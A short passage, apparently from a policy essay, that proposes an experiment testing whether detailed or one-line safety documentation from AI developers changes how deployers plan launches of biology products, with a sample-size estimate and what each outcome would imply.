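There seems to be little public evidence that deployers start from the developer's information, as the Institute recommends. The companies that told NIST they wanted standardised documentation presumably use some documentation, though perhaps only to look up prices, input limits and licence terms.

Researchers could test this directly by recruiting people who choose AI models for their companies and asking them to plan the launch of a biology product. Half would get a one-line safety result, and the other half a full report with the five details and the configuration tested. The researchers would count how many people in each group chose to check users' identities. If the true rates were 30% and 50%, the study would need about 93 people per group for 80% power. Each participant would spend an afternoon on it. A third group could get the short version for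 deployers.

If the full report made no difference but the short version did, developers should put more effort into clear instructions for deployers and write the detailed report for specialists. If neither made a difference, it would be better to rely on developers' own filters and on contracts, at least for closed models.
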